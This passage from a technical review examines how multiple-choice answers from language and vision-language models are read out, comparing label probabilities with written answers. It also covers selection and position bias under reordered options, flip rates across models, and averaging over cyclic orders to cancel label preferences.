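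Two studies from 2024, by overlapping teams, measured how often this happened in the instruction-tuned text models of the time. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six models 414 survey questions about public issues, with the options for each question in ten random orders. They used four instructions, ranging from a plain request to select an option to a requirement that the answer start with a single letter. To identify the choice in each written answer, they trained a separate model on replies they had labelled by hand.

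The mismatch rate reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B and was as low as 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch in five of the six models. Much of the mismatch came from refusals, because safety training had made the Llama models decline to give opinions on sensitive topics. But a considerable share remained when the models did answer.

An example in the prompt could bias label scores further toward the example's answer. One of the four instructions included a dummy question with the answer "C". With that instruction, "C" was Llama 2 70B's most likely label about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

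Mismatch also occurred on MMLU, where each question has a correct answer. The figures for Gemma come from the second study, *Look at the Text*, and the others from *My Answer is C*:

| Text-only model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
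| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

Label scores gave much lower accuracy when the readouts disagreed often. When the readouts disagreed on about a tenth of the questions, their accuracies were almost the same, because each was right on some questions that the other got wrong. Two readouts can therefore have similar accuracies without always picking the same options.

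In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues found that part of the problem was where in the response they scored the labels. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", and the Llama models began with a space token. Scoring the labels after these openings made the choices slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

The study measured stability by the entropy of the chosen contents across several random orders of the options. Entropy is zero if the model always chooses the same content and grows as the choices spread out. For Llama 2 7B, it was 1.04 with label scores and 0.68 with written answers. For Gemma, it was 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral, which nearly always started its written answers with a letter, it was 0.52 with both methods. Typing errors in the question produced a similar pattern. For the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, written answers also showed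 less selection bias than label scores corrected for label preferences.

The survey questions gave the same result for five of the six models, but Mixtral's label choices were more stable than its written answers. Refusals may exaggerate the stability of written answers, since a model that refuses in all ten orders counts as perfectly consistent.

### Agreement with human readers

By 2025, newer models showed much less mismatch as long as the prompt fixed the answer format. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested eight instruction-tuned text models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Four people read 1,000 replies to questions from a corrected part of MMLU and noted which option each reply chose, if any. The researchers compared these readings with the label readout, with pattern matching and with xFinder, a language model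 trained to extract answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. On the scale used here, 100 is perfect:

| Method | No format required | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed format required | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label readout | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Pattern matching | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
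| Second human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

When the prompt required a format such as "Answer: C", the label readout closely matched the answers people read in the replies. Without that requirement, it matched them much less often, even though average accuracy was similar, at 58.3% with the label readout and 59.7% with xFinder.

Extracting the choice from a written answer can also introduce errors. Pattern matching misses replies in unexpected forms, and xFinder almost never flagged replies whose reasoning contradicted their final answer. One such reply said that most of the prehistoric statuettes called Venus figurines come from Europe, but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies of this kind and 1,000 that argued for several answers. The larger version of xFinder marked only 1.9% of the first group and 10.9% of the second as having no valid answer.

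An extractor may also solve the question itself. When the researchers gave the larger xFinder replies that were deliberately written to choose no option, it still named one in up to 67.6% of cases on ARC-Challenge, and 82.3% of the options it named in that test were correct. The tested model then gets credit for the extractor's knowledge.

### Mismatch with images

Few studies have measured the mismatch in vision-language models. *CBVLM* (2025), a method for classifying medical images, avoids first-token probabilities because of the findings on text models. It instead searches the written replies for a letter followed by a closing bracket, a pattern that seldom occurs mid-sentence, and uses a second language model if the search fails.

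The results of Rosenthal and colleagues allow an indirect estimate of how often label scores and written answers disagree. Every written answer from Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL consisted of a valid label. If a model writes its most likely token and that token is a label, that label must also have the highest score. The disagreement rate for these two models should therefore be close to zero on short-answer prompts like those in the study. It could be large for LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5, which never produced a valid label with some formats.

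### Labels read before reasoning

The mismatch takes a different form when a model reasons before it answers. The probability that it eventually gives the answer $\ell$ is

$$P(\text{final answer} = \ell) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(\ell \mid x, r)$$

where $r$ runs over all the reasoning texts the model could write. A label readout at the end of the prompt measures $p(\ell \mid x)$, the probability that the letter comes next with no reasoning at all. The top label can differ between the two even if the tester has made no mistake. A model may favour B at a glance, then count the fruit in the picture and settle on C.

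*Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) tested how a reasoning instruction affects label scores, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with and without images. The researchers added "Let me think step by step." to the end of the prompt but still read the label scores at the next position, before the model had written anything. They compared these scores with those from the same prompt without the sentence, and with the answers the model gave after writing out its reasoning. The added sentence could break the readout because the natural continuation is then an explanation, and the label scores at that point are a poor guide to the answer the explanation would lead to. The researchers also repeated the test with the options in five other orders and with option texts in place of labels.

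Reasoning before answering helps more in some subjects than in others. Molfese and colleagues found that models that had to answer in a fixed format scored 43.6% on science and mathematics questions, and 47.2% when they reasoned first. On humanities questions, they scored 55.0% either way. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur (2026) also found that reasoning often raises accuracy. In about half the cases, it helped even when the models saw the options without the question, so part of the gain can come from clues in the options.

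Reading the labels after the reasoning avoids the problem, but the probabilities depend on that reasoning text and, as Licht found, one label gets nearly all of the probability. To estimate the probability in the formula, the tester has to generate many reasoning texts and count the final answers.

### When labels are the better choice

Base models are usually scored on either labels or option texts. Labels suit models that have learned the multiple-choice format, and option texts suit smaller or less trained ones. A tester who does not know which to use can follow OLMES, which runs both and keeps the higher score. This helps compare weak models with strong ones, although their scores may then reflect different abilities.

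Label scoring helps with small models that ignore the requested format, and it can also score questions that a model refuses to answer. Llama 2 7B refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, so its written answers scored nothing there, but its label scores still gave a result. Testers should count the refusals if they want to know what users will see, but may prefer label scores if they want to know what the model can recognise.

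Label scoring also uses no extractor, so an extractor's mistakes or knowledge cannot affect the score. The probabilities also show changes that don't affect accuracy. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.10 to 0.30 during training while a wrong one stays at 0.40, accuracy does not change. Qian and colleagues compared measures using both labels and option texts, and found the probability of the correct answer the most informative. It won 93% of its comparisons for the small models and 63% for the larger ones, while accuracy won 6% and 37%, respectively.

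For an instruction-tuned model that answers directly, a tester can check the label scores with little compute by counting how often the most likely next token in the whole vocabulary is a label. If it nearly always is, the model's written answers will rarely differ from the choices given by the label scores. If it often is not, the tester can generate replies to the questions where another token ranks first and see which options the replies name.

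## How option order and labels change the answer

A model's choice can change when the tester reorders the options or renames their labels, even though the picture, the question and the content of the options stay the same. One cause is selection bias, a preference for certain labels or positions regardless of content. This can be token bias, a preference for a symbol such as "A" wherever it appears, or position bias, a preference for a place such as the first line, whichever symbol marks it. In an ordinary prompt "A" is always on the first line, so a preference for "A" could come from either bias.

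### Separating the symbol from the place

The simplest test is to move the correct answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, studied 20 text-only models. They took GPT-3.5's choice from the first token it wrote and every other model's choice from the label probabilities. Then they moved the correct content of every MMLU question to the same label and measured accuracy again:

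| Text-only model | Original order | Correct at A | Correct at B | Correct at C | Correct at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-Instruct 40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

In the original order, Llama 30B trailed GPT-3.5 by 14 points. With every correct answer at A, it led by 3.

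A label's recall is the share of questions the model gets right among those whose correct answer has that label. Zheng and colleagues measured selection bias as the standard deviation of recall across labels, which is zero if the model does equally well at every label. Counting how often a model picks "A" would not distinguish a preference for "A" from a dataset in which "A" is often correct.

Moving the correct answer to A also moves it to the first line, so this test cannot separate token bias from position bias. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran two more tests. In one, they printed the labels in a scrambled order, such as B, D, A, C, so that position bias no longer favoured any one label. In the other, they removed the labels and had the model choose among the option contents, which leaves only position bias. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with normal labels,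 5.1 with scrambled labels and 1.0 without labels. They concluded that token bias was a main cause of selection bias. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, had instead attributed the order sensitivity of text models to position bias and uncertainty.

Removing the labels also changes the readout, which may explain part of the drop in bias. GPT-3.5 had to write out the option it chose, and for the other models the researchers compared length-normalised probabilities of the option texts. Without labels, Llama 13B had little bias left, but Llama 30B and Falcon 40B still had a pronounced bias. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, the bias on MMLU rose slightly, which suggests that token bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other.

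Another way to separate the two is to reverse the labels and keep the contents in place. Suppose the lines of the fruit prompt still read apple, pear, plum, fig, but the labels now run D, C, B, A. When the model is unsure, its preference shows in what it picks:

| The model favours | Labels A, B, C, D | Labels D, C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| the symbol "A" | "A", first line (apple) | "A", last line (fig) |
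| the first line | "A", first line (apple) | "D", first line (apple) |

Reversed or scrambled labels are unusual, however, and can make it harder for the model to match each option with its label. Scrambling them lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU from 67.2% to 63.9%. A drop in accuracy alone therefore doesn't prove that the model prefers certain labels, and the tester has to look at which labels it chose.

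Zheng and colleagues found no simple source for the preferences. Models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data, favoured different labels. A single model tended to favour similar labels across subjects, but adding solved examples to the prompt could change which labels it favoured. Llama 30B, for example, avoided C without examples and favoured it with five. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled and to consider them without bias did not help. The researchers then developed a numerical correction called PriDe.

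### Requiring the right answer in every order

Much of the early evidence with images comes from Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*. They used the label readout on nine text models and ten vision-language models, and counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every possible order of the options. Four options have 24 orders. For some of the vision-language models, accuracy in per cent was:

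| Vision-language model | A-OKVQA, one order | A-OKVQA, every order | MMBench, one order | MMBench, every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | 77.9 | 55.4 | 67.1 | 45.5 |
| LLaVA-13B | 63.1 | 25.9 | 59.1 | 31.3 |
| Otter (Llama 7B) | 58.0 | 28.3 | 55.2 | 19.7 |
| LLaVA-7B | 52.9 | 0.1 | 46.0 | 5.1 |

Zong and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 25% and note that many fall below it. That baseline is too high for the stricter rule, which requires a correct answer in all 24 orders. A model that guessed afresh in each order would almost never meet this requirement, and one that always chose "A" would score zero. A score below 25% means that, on most questions, the model gave a wrong answer in at least one order, but it doesn't show that the model did worse than guessing.

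They also argue that position bias cannot explain the drop. Llama 2 13B, a text model, scored between 36.2% and 59.1% on MMLU when they moved the correct answer to a fixed label, but 18.3% when the model had to answer correctly in every order. They infer that the arrangement of the wrong options matters too. It may matter, but these figures do not prove it, because the score for every order will also be lower than the score at any single label if some questions fail only when the answer is at A and others only when it is at D. The two sets of figures are also not strictly comparable. MPT-7B scored 3.5% when it had to be right in every order but 0.8% with the correct answer at A, which is impossible if both tests used the same questions and prompts.

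The test with two options is more informative because swapping them changes only the label and position of each answer. When the researchers cut the MMLU questions down to the correct answer and one wrong option, Llama 2 7B answered 63.3% of questions correctly in one order, but only 20.3% correctly in both orders. Vicuna 13B fell from 73.0% to 28.1%. Preferences for labels or positions can therefore cause very large drops even without changes in the order of the wrong options.

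These models all date from 2023 or earlier. Later work found the same kinds of preference in newer vision-language models, but with large differences between models.

### Harder options, stronger preferences

Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether selection bias grows as the options become harder to tell apart. They built 63,894 questions from existing collections of pictures of birds, dogs, aircraft, cars, food and wild species. The model sees a picture and chooses the matching description from four. For a yellow-headed blackbird, the wrong options describe things such as vehicles and food at the easy level, other birds at the medium level, and very similar blackbirds at the hard level. The researchers set these levels by measuring the similarity between descriptions, and they spread the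 correct answers about evenly over the four labels. Each question has two versions, with and without the name of the species or vehicle model in the options.

They ran the questions with the labels ordered A, B, C, D and again with D, C, B, A. They do not say whether the option contents stayed in place, but this matters little for spotting a preference, because "A" is on the last line in the reversed order either way.

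On the bird questions without names, three models showed different patterns:

- LLaVA-1.5-13B chose the labels about evenly on easy questions. On hard ones it chose "A" nearly three times as often as "A" was correct, in both label orders. The preference followed the symbol to the bottom of the list, so this is token bias.
- InternVL2.5-8B stayed close to the true distribution on easy and medium questions and leaned moderately towards "A" on hard ones.
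- Qwen2.5-VL-3B leaned mildly towards "A" on easy questions, even when "A" came last. On hard questions with reversed labels it chose "D", now on the first line, far too often. For the normal label order, the study's text names C as the favourite and its figure captions name A. If it was A, the model favoured the first line in both orders, which is position bias. If it was C, symbol and place interacted in a less regular way.

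Accuracy on the same bird questions was as follows, in per cent, with normal labels before the slash and reversed labels after it:

| Vision-language model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100 / 100 | 99.4 / 99.0 | 64.9 / 63.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 100 / 100 | 98.7 / 99.1 | 62.2 / 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100 / 92.6 | 99.1 / 88.6 | 61.8 / 46.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 100 / 94.7 | 91.8 / 82.8 | 37.5 / 34.7 |

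Reversing the labels hardly affected the two stronger models, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost accuracy even on easy questions. On easy dog questions, its accuracy fell from 100% with normal labels to 70.3%, so difficulty recognising the dogs is unlikely to explain the drop. The reversed labels probably interfered with symbol binding, which is matching each option to its label.

Replacing the letters with numerals did not remove the bias. LLaVA-1.5-13B then favoured "1" in both label orders, so it seems to prefer the first symbol of a familiar series, whether "A" or "1". With numerals, its accuracy on hard car questions without names also fell from 40.4% to 26.1%, close to guessing.

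### Spatial questions

Zeno and colleagues (2025), in *Choosing 'Right' from Wrong*, a workshop paper, measured label preferences on questions about where objects are. Each photograph shows two objects in one of four arrangements, for example a beer bottle on an armchair, under it, to its left or to its right. The model has to pick the matching caption. Zeno and colleagues tested nine model variants with all 24 orders of the captions, so that each label was correct exactly a quarter of the time. A model without selection bias would therefore choose each label on about 25% of prompts. With the labels A to D, seven of the variants made these choices, in per cent:

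| Vision-language model (language model inside) | A | B | C | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral 7B) | 45 | 24 | 18 | 13 | 56 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna 13B) | 5 | 32 | 33 | 29 | 53 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Llama 3 8B) | 9 | 35 | 33 | 24 | 76 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 38 | 17 | 22 | 23 | 73 |
| InstructBLIP (Flan-T5 XXL) | 58 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 48 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 52 | 37 | 6 | 5 | 43 |
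| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 17 | 29 | 33 | 21 | 57 |

The shares differed from 25% by more than chance would explain in all nine variants, including the most accurate ones. The three LLaVA-1.6 variants share a design but contain different language models. One strongly favoured "A" and the other two avoided it, so the preference seems to depend on the language model at least as much as on the parts that process the picture.

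Changing the label symbols could shift a model's preferences considerably. Qwen2-VL chose the first label on 52% of prompts when it was "A", 31% when it was "a" and 22% when it was "1". Its accuracy was 43% with capital letters and 54% with either lowercase letters or numbers. The first label was on the first line in all three cases, so a fixed preference for that line cannot explain the differences.

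A model can also choose a spatial option because of its wording. This bias stays with the option's text when the options change order. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect.

### Flip rates in models from 2026

The broadest recent test is Facet-Probe, which Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) describe in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*. They ran 18 vision-language models in May 2026 and changed the order of five kinds of input: answer options, passages of evidence, retrieved documents, images, and mixtures of text and images. For the options, they drew six random orders per question and used the same six for every model. They translated each chosen letter back into its content. A question counts as a flip if the six runs produce more than one content:

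$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|\{y_{i,1}, \ldots, y_{i,6}\}| > 1\,\big]$$

Here $y_{i,k}$ is the content the model chose for question $i$ in order $k$, and the term in the sum is 1 if the six choices are not all the same and 0 if they are. The flip rates for option order were:

| Model | Flip rate | Model | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 0.09 | Qwen3.5-VL 9B | 0.40 |
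| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.11 | MedGemma 27B | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.13 | InternVL3.5 8B | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.17 | InternVL3.5 4B | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.20 | Kimi-VL-A3B | 0.45 |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 0.23 | Qwen3.5-VL 4B | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 0.27 | MedGemma 4B | 0.57 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.29 | Qwen3.5-VL 2B | 0.67 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 0.40 | Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 0.79 |

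The average was 0.36. It was higher for the order of evidence passages (0.41) and mixed inputs (0.50), and lower for retrieved documents (0.26) and images (0.24). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average over all five kinds, at 13.4%.

The any-flip rule gives high numbers because a single deviation counts as a flip. Suppose a model chooses its usual content with probability 0.95 in each order, independently of the other orders. The chance of at least one deviation is about 10% in two orders and 26% in six ($1 - 0.95^6$). Flip rates from studies with different numbers of orders are therefore not comparable.

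Some flips also have nothing to do with order, because a model can give different written answers to the same prompt. To estimate how many, Paruchuri and colleagues ran the original order six times on the two Gemini models at temperature 0, which should make the output as repeatable as possible. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, reordering the options caused more flips than repeating the prompt. The excess made up about 51–75% of the flip rate, so randomness could account for the remaining quarter to half. For option order, they report this control only for Gemini on MMLU-Pro. Reading the labels' log-probabilities involves no sampling, so it has much less of this noise.

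Facet-Probe offers limited evidence about label readouts with images. It takes the choice from written answers, and the commercial models reasoned before answering, which may explain some of their advantage over the open models. Two of the three option-order datasets, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, are text-only. The third, MathVision, contains math problems with pictures, but the study's appendix treats it separately and indicates that the rates in the table average only two datasets per kind of input. The range from 0.09 to 0.79 therefore appears to come from text questions alone.

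On MathVision, the study gives rates only for Gemini: 0.29 for the Pro model and 0.35 for Flash. In the same tests, the Pro model's rate was 0.10 on MMLU-Pro and 0.06 on CommonsenseQA. The pictures in MathVision may have made its answers less stable, or the problems there may have been harder. Newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 family, have appeared since May 2026, so the table no longer covers the strongest ones.

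### Why accuracy can stay the same

Other recent studies shuffled the options and found almost no change in accuracy. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 text-only questions from the American law school admission test, once in the original order and once shuffled. The models wrote their answers. Four of them show how the totals can hide changes in individual answers:

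| Text-only test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shuffled | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 29.7% |

The 7B model's accuracy changed by less than one point, although nearly a third of its answers switched between right and wrong. The table leaves out changes from one wrong option to another, so the total share of changed answers was probably higher.

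A model that always chose "A" would gain about as many questions as it lost after a shuffle, provided that "A" was correct equally often before and after. The near-equal gains and losses that Ku takes as a sign of random changes therefore don't, by themselves, rule out an effect of position. Zheng and colleagues saw large changes because they moved every correct answer to one label, which removes this balance.

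Two of Ku's other results are stronger evidence for randomness. The models chose the five letters about equally often. And when Ku asked the 7B model each question five times with the options in the same order, it gave the same answer every time on only 35% of them. Much of its instability would therefore have appeared without shuffling. The 0.5% for GPT-5 shows how stable a strong reasoning model can be on questions it finds easy.

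Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check with images on *VMMU*, their benchmark of 2,548 Vietnamese exam questions with charts, diagrams and traffic scenes. When they shuffled the options once, accuracy fell by only 0.33% and the models' ranking stayed the same. This supports their claim that option order did not produce the differences between models. They don't report how often individual answers changed, so the answers may have been stable, or changes from right to wrong may have offset changes from wrong to right.

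### Near-ties between options

Selection bias can change a choice only if the leading contents are close enough. A simple model of the label readout makes this clear. Suppose that a label's logit is the sum of the support $s$ for the content it carries and a fixed preference $b$ for the label itself. If pear has label $j$ and apple has label $k$, the model picks pear over apple when

$$s_{\text{pear}} - s_{\text{apple}} > b_k - b_j$$

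The same label preference can change the answer for a blurred picture but not for a clear one. Suppose the model's preference is 0.8 for A and 0 for the other labels. On a clear picture, pear may lead apple by 3, so it wins in every order. On a blurred one, pear may lead by only 0.5, so apple wins whenever it has label A. If plum and fig are far behind, that happens in 6 of the 24 orders.

This would explain why the preferences that Atabuzzaman and colleagues measured grew with difficulty, and why more capable models flipped less often in Facet-Probe, where the rank correlation between capability and average flip rate was about −0.95. Paruchuri and colleagues treat this figure as descriptive because they estimated capability from the same answers they used to count flips, and because many of the 18 models are closely related.

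Near-ties cannot explain all the effects of order and labels. Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed easy questions with reversed labels, and the LLaVA-1.6 variant with 76% accuracy on spatial questions still chose "A" only 9% of the time. Models that write out their reasoning may also develop a different argument when the order changes. Paruchuri and colleagues had Gemini classify 126 cases in which the answer changed with the order of options or evidence. It classified 58% as cases where the model had mainly constructed a justification for whichever content it chose. This is weak evidence, because Gemini received only short summaries of the answers, and classifications by Gemini and two other models agreed only modestly on a larger sample.

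None of these studies checks, question by question, whether reordering the options changes the answer more often when the top option has a small lead. Atabuzzaman and colleagues varied the similarity of the options. Greater similarity should make near-ties more common, but varying it does not measure them. Label log-probabilities make the direct test easy. The tester records the difference between the two highest in one order, then checks whether answers to questions with small differences change more often in other orders. Such a test would also fill a gap in the evidence on vision-language models, since studies that read label probabilities with images mostly cover models with at most 13 billion parameters, released by early 2025.

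## Shuffling schemes and what each cancels

If a label's score is the support for its content plus a fixed preference for the label, reordering the options moves the preference from one content to another. Suppose a picture shows a heron. The model's support is 1.0 for "heron", 0.7 for "egret", 0 for "stork" and −0.5 for "crane", and its label preferences are +0.6 for A, +0.2 for B, 0 for C and −0.8 for D. The table shows the scores in the four cyclic orders, which move the first option to the end each time:

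| Order from A to D | Heron | Egret | Stork | Crane | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| egret, stork, crane, heron | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | egret |
| stork, crane, heron, egret | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | heron |
| crane, heron, egret, stork | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 | heron |
| heron, egret, stork, crane | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −1.3 | heron |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.5 | heron |

The means equal the support for each content, because every content took every label once and the four preferences add up to zero.

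The credit the model gets for this question depends on the scoring rule. It gets 0 if the tester uses only the first order, 0.75 if the tester averages accuracy over the four orders, and 1 if the tester averages the scores before choosing an answer. It also gets 0 under CircularEval, which requires the right answer in every rotation.

### One random order per question

The scheme that needs the least compute shuffles each question's options once, and it mainly corrects an uneven answer key. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a text benchmark on Portuguese law, used GPT-4o to write questions, and the second option was correct far too often. A model with a preference for "B" would have scored well without any legal knowledge. After a shuffle, each label is correct about equally often, so the preference no longer helps.

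The preference still lowers accuracy, however. Of the 24 possible orders of the four birds, the model picks the correct answer, "heron", in 14. On a benchmark of such questions, each in one random order, it would score about 58%, even though its support for the right content is always the highest. Random ordering balances the preference across the dataset but leaves it as noise in each question.

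Reshuffling therefore barely changes dataset totals, as in Ku's test with law school questions. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling medical text questions changed the average accuracy of two models by less than one percentage point. This supports using one random order to compare averages, preferably with the same orders for every model.

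### Choosing a set of orders

To reduce the noise within each question, the tester has to run it in more than one order. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) lists several possible sets, including the original order with its reverse, the cyclic orders, random subsets and all *K*! orders of *K* options. The number of passes grows at very different rates:

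| Scheme | Passes, 4 options | Passes, 10 options | Effect on a fixed label preference, after averaging log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | 1 | Stays in full in each question |
| *m* random orders | *m* | *m* | Shrinks with the square root of *m* |
| One order and its reverse | 2 | 2 | Cancels only in part |
| Cyclic orders | 4 | 10 | Cancels |
| Cyclic orders and their reverses | 8 | 20 | Cancels |
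| All orders | 24 | 3,628,800 | Cancels |

Random orders cancel label preferences less efficiently than cyclic orders. In one random order, the difference between the model's preferences for the labels on "heron" and "egret" has a standard deviation of 0.83, well above heron's lead of 0.3. Averaging four independent random orders only reduces the standard deviation to 0.42, while averaging the four cyclic orders reduces it to zero.

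Scoring a question in one order and then in reverse puts each option's content under two mirrored labels, either A and D or B and C. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves that averaging the two log-scores cancels a preference that changes steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer labels over the inner ones. In the example, A and D average −0.1 and B and C average +0.1, so a small preference for the inner labels remains. In tests with four options, about half of the text models' label preferences, measured by standard deviation, remained after averaging.

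Adding the reversed rotations to the cyclic orders can reduce the effects of neighbouring options, though it doesn't cancel any more of a fixed label preference. In the cyclic orders above, "stork" directly follows "egret" three times and never directly precedes it. The reversed rotations balance this. "Egret" and "crane" are still always two places apart, and only a larger set of orders would change that.

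### Averaging log-probabilities or probabilities

Averaging log-probabilities over the cyclic orders cancels a fixed label preference exactly, even though the model's probabilities have a different denominator in each order. Let $s_c$ be the support for content $c$, $\ell_r(c)$ the label it has in order $r$, and $b$ the preference for a label. The log-probability of the content, renormalised over the labels, is

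$$\log q_r(c) = s_c + b_{\ell_r(c)} - \log Z_r$$

The denominator $Z_r$ is the same for all contents in one order. Every content meets every label once, so the average over the $K$ orders is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} \log q_r(c) = s_c + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell} b_\ell - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} \log Z_r$$

The last two terms are the same for every content, so the ranking depends only on $s_c$. Exponentiating the averages and renormalising gives the probabilities the model would have had without any label preference.

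Averaging the probabilities themselves does not guarantee this. Suppose the support is 0.2 for "heron" and 0 for "egret", that "stork" is too implausible to matter, and that the preferences are 3 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C:

| Order from A to C | Probability of heron | Probability of egret | Log-probability of heron minus egret |
|---|---|---|---|
| egret, heron, stork | 0.21 | 0.79 | −1.3 |
| heron, stork, egret | 0.96 | 0.04 | +3.2 |
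| stork, egret, heron | 0.21 | 0.79 | −1.3 |
| Mean | 0.46 | 0.54 | +0.2 |

The mean probability and a majority vote both choose "egret", while the mean log-probability recovers the 0.2 lead of "heron". Averaging raw probabilities also gives more weight to orders with a higher label mass. With log-probabilities, the label mass only shifts the scores of all the contents by the same amount.

Which average is better depends on the form of the bias. *BayesBench* (2026), a text-only test of how models update their beliefs, assumes that a position adds a fixed amount to the probability itself. Under that assumption, the mean probability over the rotations is exactly right. But the assumption cannot hold near 0 or 1, since adding 0.1 to a probability of 0.95, for example, would give more than 1.

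Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, compared both averages and a majority vote on two small text models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and could not distinguish the three by accuracy. The mean log-probability left the fewest order-dependent answers in all eight settings where the models were not merely guessing, so it is a sensible default when the tester has the log-probabilities.

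Minder and colleagues used this method, summing each option's label log-probabilities over four rotations. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* describes a system that applies it to images, with three statements about each picture. The system did far better than the competition's official baselines, but those used smaller models, so the result does not show how much the rotations contributed.

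### What cyclic averaging leaves

If every preference were a fixed amount per label, averages over two different sets of cyclic orders would always lead to the same choice. Khan and colleagues tested this by starting one set from the original order and the other from its reverse. They asked 1,200 text questions per model and rounded the models' weights to fewer bits (quantisation), which saves memory but can damage the model. The flip rate in the table is the share of comparisons between the two sets in which the choices differ, using either one order from each set or the average of all four:

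| Text-only model and precision | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four orders | Flip rate, one order | Flip rate, four orders | Label mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, 16 bits | 49.4% | 54.8% | 0.42 | 0.19 | 78.7% |
| 0.6B, 4 bits | 35.1% | 47.8% | 0.64 | 0.31 | 56.7% |
| 0.6B, 3 bits | 25.4% | 26.0% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 35.3% |
| 1.7B, 16 bits | 67.4% | 71.2% | 0.28 | 0.15 | 73.2% |
| 1.7B, 4 bits | 61.8% | 66.8% | 0.34 | 0.19 | 82.7% |
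| 1.7B, 3 bits | 26.6% | 28.0% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 7.6% |

Averaging the probabilities over four orders raised the 0.6B model's accuracy by 5.3 points at full precision and 12.6 points at 4 bits (from unrounded figures). The larger gain at 4 bits fits the additive model. The 4-bit version chose "A" on 78% of prompts, so it had a strong preference for that label, which averaging could cancel, and much of its support for the correct answer's content had survived quantization. At 3 bits, almost none of that support was left to recover.

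The remaining flip rates of 0.15 to 0.31 in the 16-bit and 4-bit models show that the additive model is incomplete. Some flips may come from averaging probabilities instead of log-probabilities, but averaging log-probabilities still left a flip rate of 0.27 in the 4-bit 0.6B model. The preference for a label must therefore depend partly on the question or on how the other options are arranged.

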